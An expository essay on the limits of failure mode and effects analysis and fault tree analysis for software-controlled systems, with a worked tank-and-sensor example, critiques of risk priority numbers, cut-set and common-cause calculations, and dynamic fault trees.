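# Are FMEA and Fault Tree Analysis Still Adequate for Complex Automated Systems? The Case for Formal Methods

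## Hazards, failures and the methods used to find them

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis (FTA) to work out, before a machine goes into service, how it could hurt someone. An FMEA is a table that lists the ways each part can fail and the consequences of each failure. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one unwanted outcome, such as an explosion, and branches down to the combinations of events that could produce it. Both methods are older than the microprocessor, but engineers still use them on aircraft, cars, chemical plants and robots whose behaviour now depends largely on software. Critics have argued for years that the methods miss too much in these systems, and some want to supplement or replace them with mathematical proof.

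### What hazard analysis is for

FMEA and FTA are both methods of hazard analysis, the systematic search for system states that could lead to harm. The search produces a list of hazards, with the possible causes of each, how bad its consequences would be, and what the designers propose to do about it.

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard for US weapons programmes, gives a typical timetable for hazard analysis. Soon after work on a concept begins, the contractor compiles a preliminary list of hazards, drawing partly on accident reports and safety analyses from similar older systems. In a preliminary hazard analysis, the contractor then gives each hazard an initial rating for severity and probability and identifies possible countermeasures. Next, the contractor writes design requirements to address the hazards and includes them in the hardware and software specifications.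 As the design becomes more detailed, analysts examine each subsystem, then the assembled system with its interfaces, and then the procedures for operating and maintaining it. They update the analysis when the design changes.

FMEA and FTA are techniques for parts of this work, and the department leaves the choice of technique fairly open. If the contract names none, or the contractor prefers a different one, the contractor proposes a technique for the government's programme manager to approve. A programme could therefore adopt a newer method without a change to this standard.

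The results inform the requirements first and then the design. The department ranks possible remedies by how well they work. The best is to choose a design without the hazard. If that isn't possible, designers should change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, then add protective devices, then warnings, and finally rely on signs, procedures, training and protective clothing. Someone with the proper authority must formally accept any remaining risk before the programme exposes people to it. Certification also uses the results. SAE International's *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967), an early civilian guide to FMEA that adds a ranking of how critical each failure is, recommends that reviewers give an up-to-date analysis major weight in design reviews, inspections and certifications.

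All of this depends on doing the analysis while the design can still change. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide written under a US military contract, calls for starting the work in the concept phase, presenting results at each design review, and repeating the analysis for any section the designers change. A team that fills in the table after the drawings are final still gets a record of the risks, but it is too late to use the best remedies on the department's list.

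### Hazard, failure, fault, reliability, safety

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm when combined with some condition of its surroundings. Open doors on a fast-moving train are a hazard, even if no passenger is near them. By this definition, a hazard can exist when nothing has broken.

A *failure* is the event in which a part stops doing what its specification requires. A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do. A *fault* is a defect in a part, program or design, such as a hairline crack or a wrong line of code. A fault can exist for years before it causes a failure, and it may never cause one.

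Because failure depends on a specification, some accidents involve no failure. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a driver who brakes too late to avoid the car in front. This is not a brake failure, because no designer promised that the brakes could stop the car in that distance. By the same reasoning, if nobody has specified or assumed any requirement, no behaviour can count as a failure, however much damage it does.

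*Reliability* is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Engineers often express it as the mean time between failures. The Department of Defense defines *safety* as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to property or the environment. Leveson defines it as the absence of accidents. An unguarded vat makes a plant unsafe under the department's definition even if nobody has fallen in, but not under Leveson's. The department's definition suits hazard analysis better because analysts have to work before any accident has happened, and Leveson herself tells designers to address hazards. Nobody achieves complete freedom from hazards, so engineers aim for a level of risk (a combination of severity and probability) that the responsible authority will accept.

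People who equate safety with reliability can misjudge a system in either direction. Leveson gives the example of a reliable but unsafe chemical plant, which makes its product on schedule for years while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. A fail-safe design, which enters a harmless state when something goes wrong, can be safe but unreliable. For example, if a railway signal turns red whenever its wiring breaks, and the wiring breaks every week, the signal is unreliable and trains run late, but the fault doesn't send any driver into an occupied stretch of track.

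Reliability and safety can conflict. A stronger pressure vessel bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage. Safety requirements can also conflict with each other. Train doors must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere if passengers need to escape a fire. Someone has to decide which requirement takes priority and when, because better door motors won't resolve the conflict.

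The difference between hazards and failures matters for FMEA and FTA because both methods were developed to analyze failures. An engineer who treats reliability as a proxy for safety will look for parts that break, and may miss a hazard that arises when every part works.

### Two directions of search

PTC's *FTA Overview*, a software vendor's manual, draws the standard distinction between FMEA, which is inductive, or bottom-up, and FTA, which is deductive, or top-down. In an FMEA of the train doors, an analyst picks a part, such as the relay that feeds a door motor, supposes that its contacts have welded shut, and follows the effects up to the door, the carriage and the passengers. In an FTA, the analyst starts with "doors open while the train is moving" and asks what could cause that, then what could cause each of those causes.

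The bottom-up search covers every part on the list, including parts that nobody had worried about, but it normally considers failures one at a time. The top-down search handles combinations of failures well, but it covers only the outcomes that someone thought to put at the top. Many projects therefore use both, and the Reliability Analysis Center lists data for building fault trees among the things an FMECA provides.

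FMEA came out of US military reliability work after the Second World War. *History of Risk Assessment* (Rausand and Haugen, 2020) traces it to MIL-P-1629, a military guideline of 1949. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) found that authors disagree about the year and the inventor, and that some credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were already using it by then. The origin of fault trees is clearer. Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced them in 1962, in a safety study of the launch control system for the Minuteman nuclear missile, and Ericson (1999) names H. Watson and A. Mearns as the developers.

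Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, applied the Bell method to a later version of the missile system. It aimed to calculate the probability of an inadvertent or faulty launch, identify the failures that contributed too much to that probability, and recommend corrections. Seven companies, including Boeing, were to draw fault trees for their own equipment and attach their failure mode analyses as supporting data, so the two methods were used together almost from the start.

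Under two of Boeing's written ground rules, analysts were to assume that failures occur "in a random manner" and to start from the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated". The plan covered test gear, maintenance equipment and improper flight instructions as well as worn-out parts, but the probabilities were based on random failure, and analysts took the design to be correct. These assumptions were sensible for electromechanical equipment of that period, but neither suits software.

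### What software changed

Software does not wear out as a relay does. Its faults are present when it is installed, and they cause an error each time a particular sequence of inputs occurs. A second relay can guard against the first one sticking, but a second copy of a program does not protect against a mistake in the program, because both copies contain it. Leveson therefore lists replication among the measures that worked for electromechanical parts but do not work for accidents arising from software.

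Failure rates are also hard to estimate for software. An engineer can estimate how often a type of relay sticks by counting stuck relays, but most programs are written once for one job. The Department of Defense acknowledges that finding the probability of failure of a single software function is "difficult at best" and that past data cannot supply it. The department instead has programmes grade each software function by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control the software has. The scale of control runs from software that acts with no possibility of safe intervention down to software with no bearing on safety. The grade determines how much checking the function gets, but the department states explicitly that it does not measure risk. For the highest grade, engineers must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code and also carry out in-depth safety testing. For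 the lowest grade that still counts as safety-relevant, safety testing alone is enough. Completing every required task gives a programme better grounds for confidence, but it does not produce a failure probability that can be used in a fault tree.

Software also makes it easy to add modes, which are designated conditions of the system such as operation, test or maintenance. Each mode has its own rules about which inputs count, and a command that is harmless in one mode may be dangerous in another. Computers bring together functions that once had separate boxes and wiring. When these functions share a processor, memory and power supply, a function that nobody regarded as critical can delay a critical one.

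The order of inputs also matters, because most control programs store something about earlier ones. The same sensor reading can therefore produce different commands depending on what came before it. An analyst can list the ways a relay fails in a few lines, but a program with a dozen internal yes-or-no variables has 2¹², or 4,096, possible combinations of their values, before counting the orders in which they can arise. Leveson calls the result "intellectual unmanageability", meaning that designers can no longer think through all the states their system might enter.

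One response is to use formal methods, which describe a system mathematically and reason about it by sound logical rules. Engineers use them for formal verification, which means proving that a model or program meets its specification or finding where it does not. For a small enough model, such a proof can cover every combination and order of events, which a team filling in a table by hand will not achieve.

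### Three positions

Engineers who argue about whether FMEA and FTA are still adequate tend to hold one of three views.

Some think FMEA and fault tree analysis suffice if people apply them well. Ericson says fault trees cover software, humans, procedures and timing as well as hardware, provided the user knows when, why and how to use the method. On this view, a missed hazard is evidence of a poor analysis rather than a flaw in the method. No single accident can refute this, because anyone can add the missing branch to the tree afterwards. To test it, researchers would need to have competent teams analyse a system without knowing its hazards beforehand, then compare the results with those from other methods.

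Others think FMEA and FTA still handle broken parts well but need a complement to catch wrong requirements, bad timing and unsafe interactions. The Department of Defense's separate treatment of software amounts to such a compromise. Candidates for the complement include formal verification and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts look for commands that would be unsafe in some context as well as for failed parts.

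The most radical view is that FMEA and fault trees should be abandoned. Leveson writes that incremental improvements to traditional safety engineering have brought no significant gain in the ability to build safer systems, and she calls for "a paradigm change". She also expects the new techniques to cost less, which trials can check. Her replacement is based on systems theory and a different account of how accidents happen, not on mathematical proof. Whether to drop FMEA and fault trees is therefore a separate question from whether to adopt formal methods.

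### A tank, a pump and two sensors

A small system is enough to try the methods on. A pump fills a tank and runs as long as a relay keeps its circuit closed. Two level sensors, A and B, sit near the top of the tank, and each reads either "high" or "not high". A software controller takes both readings and opens the relay when either sensor reads high, which stops the pump.

The program has one exception. Technicians have to calibrate the sensors from time to time, and during calibration a sensor's reading may have nothing to do with the level in the tank. While a sensor is under calibration, the controller leaves its reading out. The complete rule is:

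Stop the pump if (A reads high and A is not under calibration) or (B reads high and B is not under calibration).

The hazard is liquid overflowing the rim. The harm depends on the liquid and the surroundings. Water on a concrete floor is a nuisance, but hot caustic soda overflowing above a walkway can blind someone.

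## Failure mode and effects analysis, step by step

An FMEA of the tank begins with deciding how finely to divide it. The team could treat the controller as one part, as three (power supply, processor and output circuit), or as several hundred components on a circuit board. The US military standard *Procedures for Performing A Failure Mode Effects and Criticality Analysis* lets each programme choose the level of detail to suit its complexity, funding and schedule. A coarse division keeps the table short but can hide important distinctions. For example, the single entry "Controller dead" covers a controller that fails with its output on and one that fails with its output off, but the pump keeps running in only one of these cases.

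The team then lists the parts, or the functions they perform. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review for the Finnish nuclear safety programme, advises drawing a block diagram first so that everyone on the team understands the system the same way. The team writes down each part's failure modes, which are the ways it can fail. A relay, for example, can stick open or stick closed. For hardware, most failure modes come from operating experience and manufacturers' data.

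The analyst traces the effects of each failure mode from the neighbouring parts to the whole system, assuming that everything else works, and records how anyone would notice the failure and which safeguards would limit the harm. The team then ranks the rows, decides what to change, gives each change an owner and a deadline, and revises the table after the design changes. Practice varies a good deal. In *Failure mode and effects analysis of software-based automation systems*, Haapanen and Helminen (2002) attribute the variety of interpretations and standards to the method's popularity.

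The table below has four rows for the tank. In this example, the liquid is hot caustic soda, and the relay stays in its last position if the controller stops sending signals. S, O and D are illustrative scores for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection.

| Part and failure mode | Local effect | Effect on the tank | Detection and safeguards | S × O × D | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
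| Sensor A stuck low | Controller never receives "high" from A | None, because B still stops the pump | B is the safeguard; nobody notices before the next calibration | 3 × 4 × 9 = 108 | Sound an alarm when A and B disagree |
| Relay stuck closed | Pump circuit stays closed despite the command to open | Overflow | No safeguard; an operator on rounds may notice | 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 | Add a second relay in series |
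| Controller hardware dead | No more commands; relay stays where it was | Overflow if the pump was running | No safeguard; a status lamp goes out in the control room | 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 | Use a relay that springs open when the signal stops |
| Pump stopped | No flow | Tank does not fill; no overflow | An operator on rounds may notice | 5 × 4 × 5 = 100 | Keep a spare pump |

The relay and the controller are both single points of failure, so one failure in either is enough to cause the hazard. FMEA is good at finding these. Without it, someone worried about overflow might have bought a third sensor, which would not protect against a welded relay. The pump row describes a reliability problem that has no bearing on overflow, but the team can't know that until it has filled in the row.

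Revising the table means adding rows as well as changing scores. With a second relay in series, one stuck relay no longer causes an overflow, but the new relay has its own failure modes, and each needs a row. The timing of the analysis also matters. Aerospace Corporation's *Space Vehicle Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) Guide* (2009) was written in response to a series of US space programmes that discovered critical failures and single failure points only during integration and testing, or in orbit.

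### The risk priority number

The product in the fifth column is the risk priority number (RPN). Each of the three scores runs from 1 to 10, so the RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice. Teams usually work down from the highest RPN or set a threshold. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* examined every failure mode that scored 100 or more, a cut-off chosen partly to keep the list manageable.

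The same cut-off gives odd results for the tank. The stuck sensor ranks first, although it doesn't cause a spill on its own. The stopped pump and the stuck relay both score 100, although the relay failure can blind someone and the pump failure only reduces production. The dead controller, which can also blind someone, scores 60 and is left off the list.

These results arise from multiplying ordinal scores, which give only an order. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that a 4 ranks above a 2 but does not stand for twice as much, so multiplying the scores has no definite meaning. If the team had labelled its worst severity 20 instead of 10, the order of the severities would be the same, but the relay would score 200 and the pump would still score 100. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of labels, so it can't give the team much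 information about risk.

Shebl and her co-authors also describe several oddities of the scale that an earlier critic, Bowles, had pointed out. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. No multiple of 11 is possible, because no score is divisible by 11. The highest value is 1,000 and the next is 900. The values 60, 72 and 120 can each arise from 24 different combinations of scores. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the RPN when the other two scores are both 8, but only 24 when they are 3 and 8. The gaps would do little harm if teams used the numbers only to rank rows, but the ties and uneven steps are worse because they affect the ranking itself.

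*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) objects that an easily detected failure gets a much lower RPN although the hazard is no smaller. The objection is fair when nobody can act on the warning. The status lamp helped lower the dead controller's RPN to 60, but caustic soda keeps flowing until an operator sees the lamp and reaches the pump. The lower score would make sense if the lamp also cut the power.

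Careful teams did not rely on the RPN alone. Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, notes that earlier automotive practice required attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. That rule would put the dead controller back on the list. Some people who know the RPN's faults still use it. A proton therapy group's *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses RPNs but acknowledges in an appendix that they are "not reliably suited for prioritization".

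### Action priority

The car industry has moved away from the RPN. In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, merged their FMEA manuals into one handbook, which replaces the RPN with a lookup table for "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). According to a presentation for suppliers (Gray, 2019), the table assigns each of the 1,000 combinations of scores to high, medium or low priority, giving most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. A team can't lower a priority without taking action, according to a correction to the handbook (AIAG, 2020). SAE International (2021) added the method to its own FMEA standard.

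A lookup table avoids the multiplication, and its designers can rank a possible blinding above a lost batch. It still relies on the same three judgements, and because it sorts 1,000 combinations into three classes, it produces more ties than multiplication does.

Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, compared the two rankings directly. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored the same 63 failure modes in a radiotherapy process. Under the older approach, the researchers selected the top quarter of RPNs and anything with a severity of at least 8. Under the newer one, they selected everything with high or medium action priority. Because the physicists disagreed, the researchers combined their scores in three ways:

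| How the nine scores were combined | Selected by RPN and severity | Selected by action priority |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each score | 24 | 8 |
| Highest of each score | 30 | 38 |
| Highest severity, lowest occurrence, average detection | 30 | 7 |

Rangel and colleagues preferred action priority, which they found quicker, clearer and apparently less sensitive to differences in scoring. Their counts don't support the last point very well, because action priority selected between 7 and 38 failure modes depending on how the researchers combined the scores. The number selected by the older rule varied less, partly because that rule always selects about a quarter of the list.

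The main comparison used the last row of the table, where 19 failure modes had a severity of 8 or more. The action priority table did not select 16 of them, including a collision between the machine and the patient. Leaving them out may be right if these events are rare enough. The researchers did not compare either list with later accidents, so we can't tell from the study which one a hospital should trust.

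### Do separate teams find the same failures?

An FMEA can rank only the failures that the team has listed. In 2009 Shebl and her colleagues had two hospital teams in the same English NHS trust carry out separate FMEAs of how two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, are prescribed, given and monitored. The teams agreed on the main steps of the process. Each identified 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, so each team missed 33 that the other had found.

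Shebl and colleagues then compared the results with the trust's incident reports for the previous three years. Of the 22 relevant reports, 13 described types of failure that the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine concerned omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The sample is small, and staff don't report everything, but neither multidisciplinary team had listed omitted doses, which are about as simple as a failure mode can be.

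People disagree about scores as well. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a UK radiotherapy centre scored 34 failure modes individually before meeting to agree on scores. For 17, the individual scores differed by more than five points on at least one of the ten-point scales. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis* compared two institutions that used a similar radiotherapy technique. The failure mode ranked first at one was fifteenth at the other, largely because the detection scores differed by almost a factor of three. The nine Ontario physicists also found detection the hardest score to agree on, even after discussion.

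*Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* reports a more encouraging result. One group had full FMEA training with group discussion, another had an abbreviated version, and only 5% of their RPNs showed a statistically significant difference. This suggests modest training can make scoring fairly consistent, but it doesn't show that the groups would have listed the same failures, which is where the antibiotic teams differed most.

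All of these trials took place in hospitals, where much of the process consists of people's actions. Teams analysing relays can start from a parts list and a catalogue of failure modes, so they would probably agree more than the hospital teams did about prescriptions. Software is closer to the hospital case because it has no such catalogue.

### Functions, software and diagnostics

In a functional FMEA, the team lists the system's functions instead of its parts. One function of the tank system is to stop the pump when the tank is full. The system might fail to stop the pump, stop it too late, stop it when the tank is half empty, or stop it and then restart it. The team can consider all of these failures before anyone has chosen a relay or written any code.

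Most software FMEAs work at this level. Teikari explains that engineers often assemble control programs from ready-made function blocks whose internals they can't see, so they can analyse what a block does but not how it might go wrong inside. Even with full access to the code, they would struggle to list every fault. *Suitability of Fault Modes and Effects Analysis for Regulatory Assurance* (Betancourt, Birla and colleagues, 2011), a joint study by US and French nuclear safety bodies, reports that the decision to shut down a reactor typically depends on more than 50 measurements, each with more than 100 possible values. That makes over 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, combinations of inputs, and a program could handle any of them incorrectly.

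Betancourt and colleagues considered two ways of reducing these possibilities to a usable list. One is to list causes, such as a missing requirement or a requirement that a programmer misread. An analyst can trace the effects of "relay stuck closed" through a circuit, but not those of "missing requirement", which doesn't describe any particular behaviour. The other is to list the ways a software module can misbehave. Its result may be late or wrong, it may do something unwanted, or it may interfere with another module. These failures are specific enough to list, but their effects depend on details such as the order in which the processor runs the modules, so a late result might be harmless or disastrous. Analysts who can't work through those details have to assume the worst, and they end up entering "safety function may fail" in many of the rows.

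The study concluded that FMEA contributes little when a regulator needs assurance that software is safe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Research Information Letter 1002* reached a similar view after the agency's staff consulted experts and reviewed more than 150 documents. They found eleven different sets of failure modes for digital safety systems and six methods of software FMEA, and saw no sound technical basis for requiring any of the six. Neither document dismisses FMEA for designers. Betancourt and colleagues acknowledge that other engineers have used it to discover safety requirements and to check that a design reaches a safe state when a component malfunctions, and even an incomplete list of failure modes can be useful for those purposes.

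Failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA) extends the table in another direction, towards measured failure rates. Engineers developed it in the late 1980s for equipment that tests itself automatically. For each failure mode of each component, the analyst enters a failure rate, decides whether the failure is dangerous, and estimates the fraction of such failures that the automatic tests will catch. The rate of dangerous failures that escape detection is then

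λ(dangerous, undetected) = λ(dangerous) × (1 − diagnostic coverage).

Suppose the tank's relay fails 200 times per billion hours of operation, half of those failures leave it stuck closed, and a monitoring contact catches 90% of them. The dangerous undetected rate is 200 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 10 per billion hours. Unlike an RPN, this number has units, and engineers can check it against field data. It doesn't cover mistakes in the control program, which have no such failure rate. The AIAG and VDA handbook includes a similar but less numerical supplement to FMEA, in which teams rate how well a vehicle monitors itself and responds to faults while in use.

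### Failures taken one at a time

The European space standard for FMEA considers "each single elementary failure mode", according to DIN, the German standards institute that publishes it. Considering failures one at a time limits the work. A machine with 500 parts and three failure modes per part needs 1,500 rows, and covering every pair of failures in different parts would take 1,122,750 more. Even single-failure analysis can take more time than people have. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a six-month hospital trial, staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. Seven of the other 11 were not done for lack of time. Software can generate the rows if someone has built a suitable model of the system, but a person filling in a worksheet usually stops at single failures.

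The row for sensor A lists the effect on the tank as "none, because B still stops the pump", which is true only while B is in service. If A sticks while a technician is calibrating B, the controller ignores B and receives no signal from A, so the tank overflows. Some worksheets have a column for the phase of operation. A team that entered "B under calibration" there could catch this case, since it involves only one failure.

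Now suppose that nothing has failed and technicians are calibrating both sensors at once. The controller leaves out both readings, as its rule requires. Neither half of the stop condition can be true, so the pump runs until the tank overflows. No row in the table leads to this result, because the relay, pump and controller hardware are all working correctly. "Under calibration" isn't a failure mode of a sensor either, because the designers provided for it. Adding rows for sensors stuck high, broken wires and burnt-out motors would not help, because each of those rows also begins with a component failure.

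A similar fault occurred at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. A protection computer there was required to trip its channel, a step towards shutting down the reactor, if redundant input cards in that channel failed. Betancourt and colleagues recount that in 2005 engineers discovered the updated software would instead keep using the last good value, because someone had mistranslated the requirement. They argue that FMEA could not have found this, since it doesn't compare the code with what the plant needs. An analyst working from the original requirements would have written "channel trips" in the effects column, so the table would not have shown the fault.

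### What a good team can add

Defenders of FMEA reply that it can find more than its textbook form suggests. A functional FMEA of the tank would include the row "pump does not stop when the tank is full", and a team looking for causes might well ask when the controller ignores its sensors. Strictly speaking, the controller hasn't failed, because it does what its specification says, but few engineers would leave the row out for that reason. Teams can also apply FMEA to the calibration procedure itself, where "technician starts on B before finishing A" is an obvious entry. For software, *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis* lists 29 functional failure modes that teams can start from.

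Prompts from other methods can also help. Teikari describes the safety analysis of a Korean reactor protection system, in which engineers used a system-level FMEA to identify hazards that software could contribute to. They then worked through a checklist from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a related method in which a team considers deviations from normal operation. One item was an operator starting a bypass at the wrong time. Applying that item to the tank leads almost directly to the two sensors under calibration.

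These are reasonable replies, and they make it unfair to judge FMEA by its worksheet alone. But in each of them, the team finds the problem only if someone asks about a situation in which every part works, and the parts list doesn't prompt that question. Asking "why might the pump not stop?" is a small top-down search of the kind that fault trees make systematic. Measuring how often real teams ask such questions would take trials against other methods, and the omitted doses are a reason not to assume that they always will. A project that relies on FMEA can at least improve its chances by adding a column for operating modes, listing functions as well as parts, and having two teams draft their lists separately. The two antibiotic teams listed 83 different failures between them, two-thirds more than either listed alone.

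## Fault tree analysis, step by step

Fault tree analysis covers the combinations of failures that an FMEA worksheet usually leaves out. The unwanted outcome at the top of the tree is called the *top event*. The analyst traces its causes down to *basic events*, such as a stuck relay, which aren't broken down any further.

For the tank, the top event is "pump keeps running when the tank is full". The wording affects which causes the tree includes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) shows this with a pipe that has two valves in a row. The top event "no flow at the far end" has three single causes, because either valve can block or the source can be empty. No single cause is enough to produce "flow when there should be none", which requires both valves to let liquid through while the source supplies it.

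### Drawing the tree

Gates show how events combine. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, while the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. The analyst looks for the immediate causes of each event and moves down one step at a time, which Stamatelatos and colleagues call the "Think Small" rule. Someone who jumped straight from "pump keeps running" to "sensors didn't report a high level" would miss the relay and the controller.

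Working from the parts of the tank system gives this tree:

- Pump keeps running when the tank is full (OR)
  - Relay stuck closed
  - Controller does not command the relay to open (OR)
    - Controller hardware dead
    - Controller receives no "high" reading (AND)
      - Sensor A stuck low
      - Sensor B stuck low

Under the handbook's "No Miracles" rule, analysts can't count on a lucky second failure, such as the pump motor burning out just before the liquid reaches the rim. The handbook also advises against too much detail. A valve has over a hundred parts, but few have usable failure data, and in NASA's experience, more trees were too detailed than not detailed enough.

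Joining the rows of an FMEA does not produce a fault tree, because the rows don't show how causes combine. An FMEA is still useful for checking whether a tree has left out a basic event. Sharvia, Kabir and colleagues point out in *Model-based Dependability Analysis* that analysts usually build FMEAs and fault trees by hand and can make mistakes, although software can now compute fault trees from a model of the system.

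### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a set that no longer does so. With A and B for the stuck sensors, R for the relay, C for the controller hardware, a plus sign for "or" and a dot for "and", the tank's tree becomes

T = R + C + A·B.

The minimal cut sets are {R}, {C} and {A, B}. The set {A, B, R} also causes an overflow, but it isn't minimal because R alone is enough.

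Reduction becomes more useful when an event appears in several places. In a computer example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, two processors back each other up but share a power supply, P. Leaving the memory aside, the computer stops if (C1 or P) occurs and (C2 or P) occurs. Multiplying out gives

(C1 + P)·(C2 + P) = C1·C2 + C1·P + P·C2 + P = P + C1·C2.

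The two middle terms drop out because each contains P, which is sufficient by itself. The reduced form shows that the failure of one power supply can defeat the redundancy that the diagram's AND gate suggests.

Large trees can have millions of minimal cut sets. Programs often discard those with a probability below a cutoff such as 10⁻¹². They can also use a binary decision diagram, a graph that branches on whether each basic event has occurred, to calculate the top event's probability without listing the cut sets.

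### Calculating the probability

If basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events. When all the probabilities are small, the sum of the minimal cut set probabilities, called the rare-event sum, is a good approximation of the top event's probability.

Suppose that, each time the tank fills and the pump needs to stop, each sensor has a probability of 10⁻³ of being stuck low, the relay has a probability of 10⁻⁵ of sticking closed, and the controller hardware has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being dead. These are illustrative figures. The sum is

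P(T) ≈ 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one overflow in 83,000 fillings. The sum counts occasions when two cut sets occur together more than once, so it is slightly too high, here by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

Engineers usually calculate hardware failure probabilities from failure rates. For a part with a constant failure rate λ, the probability of failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when λt is small. If a part is tested every T hours and can fail unnoticed between tests, it is out of action for an average fraction λT/2 of the time. A sensor that technicians calibrate once a year would be out of action for a fraction 10⁻³ of the time if it stuck about once in 500 years. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the sources for such rates, from records of the same component on actual missions down to general reliability handbooks.

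### When both sensors fail for the same reason

The calculation multiplied the sensors' failure probabilities, which is valid only if the sensors fail independently. But they are the same model, sit in the same caustic vapour, and have the same technician. When a single cause disables several parts, it is called a *common-cause failure*. The handbook's examples include check valves that were installed backwards and never tested afterwards.

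The simplest way to include such causes is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each part's failures also disables its duplicates. If β is 10%, the probability that both sensors stick for a shared reason is 0.1 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁴. The other 90% of failures are independent, so the probability that both sensors stick for separate reasons is (0.9 × 10⁻³)², or 8.1 × 10⁻⁷.

| Minimal cut set | Independent sensors | With 10% common cause |
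|---|---|---|
| Both sensors stuck, separate causes | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ (8%) | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ (1%) |
| Both sensors stuck, shared cause | not included | 100 × 10⁻⁶ (89%) |
| Relay stuck closed | 10 × 10⁻⁶ (83%) | 10 × 10⁻⁶ (9%) |
| Controller hardware dead | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ (8%) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ (1%) |
| Total | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The total is now about nine times higher. Under the first calculation, the team should spend its money on a second relay, but under the second, that would remove at most 9% of the risk. A third identical sensor would help even less, because under this model the shared cause would disable it too. A different type of sensor would help if it shared fewer causes of failure with the first two.

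Independence is the most important assumption in the calculation because the error from getting it wrong grows with redundancy. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider three redundant parts, each with a failure probability of 10⁻³. If the parts are independent, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻⁹. If 1% of failures are shared by all three, it is 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times higher. Engineers can check a sensor's failure rate by counting stuck sensors, but to check independence they need records of sensors failing together, which are much rarer.

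### Order, timing, repair and changes of mode

The tree described so far is a static fault tree. Ruijters and Stoelinga define it as a function that takes the set of basic events that have occurred and returns whether the top event occurs. Because a set has no order, the tree can't represent the order in which events happen. A controller failure causes an overflow only if the pump is already running when the controller fails, but the tree has a single basic event for the failure whether or not the pump is running, so the analyst has to account for the difference in that event's probability.

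Timing can make the calculated probability wrong even when failures really are independent. If technicians calibrate both sensors on the same day each year, both are most likely to be stuck just before that day. Averaged over the year, the probability that both are stuck is λ²T²/3, a third more than the (λT/2)² from multiplying their averages. A static tree can represent repair only through such averages. The graph also can't contain a loop, so analysts have to cut any feedback between a controller and the equipment it controls.

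Changes of mode matter most for the tank, because the controller ignores a sensor under calibration. The tree above has no calibration event, but an analyst who applied the "Think Small" rule strictly might have written "controller accepts no high reading from A" instead of "sensor A stuck low". That event has two causes, a stuck sensor (A) and a sensor under calibration (a). With the same change for B, the AND gate becomes

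(A + a)·(B + b) = A·B + A·b + a·B + a·b.

The last term is the overflow in which nothing has failed, so a fault tree can represent the case that the FMEA table missed. Whether it does depends on how the analyst words one box. The handbook has a symbol for events that normally occur and aren't faults, but its first ground rule tells analysts to write events as faults and "not mix successes with faults". It also says a tree includes only the faults the analyst considers realistic.

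The probability of this term depends on the maintenance schedule. Suppose calibration takes an hour per sensor per year, and the tank is equally likely to fill at any time. If technicians calibrate the sensors at unrelated times, the probability that both are out of service when the tank fills is (1/8,760)², or about 10⁻⁸. If they calibrate both during the same hour, it is 1/8,760, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is as high as the probability from all the hardware failures together. In that case, a tree that treats the two calibrations as independent underestimates the probability by a factor of 8,760.

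Dynamic fault trees extend standard ones with gates that represent some kinds of order and dependence between failures. A priority-AND gate requires its inputs to occur in a given order. A spare gate represents a backup that takes over when the main part fails, and a functional dependency gate represents one event that disables several parts. To calculate probabilities, software usually translates the tree into a Markov model, which lists the system's possible states and the rates at which it moves between them.

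The number of states grows very quickly. Ten parts that can each either work or fail have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of failures. If the order of failure matters, there are 9,864,101 possibilities. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) argues that this growth forces analysts to keep the dynamic parts of a tree small, which limits the dependencies they can represent. It also argues that the resulting models are further from the layout of the real system and harder to use.

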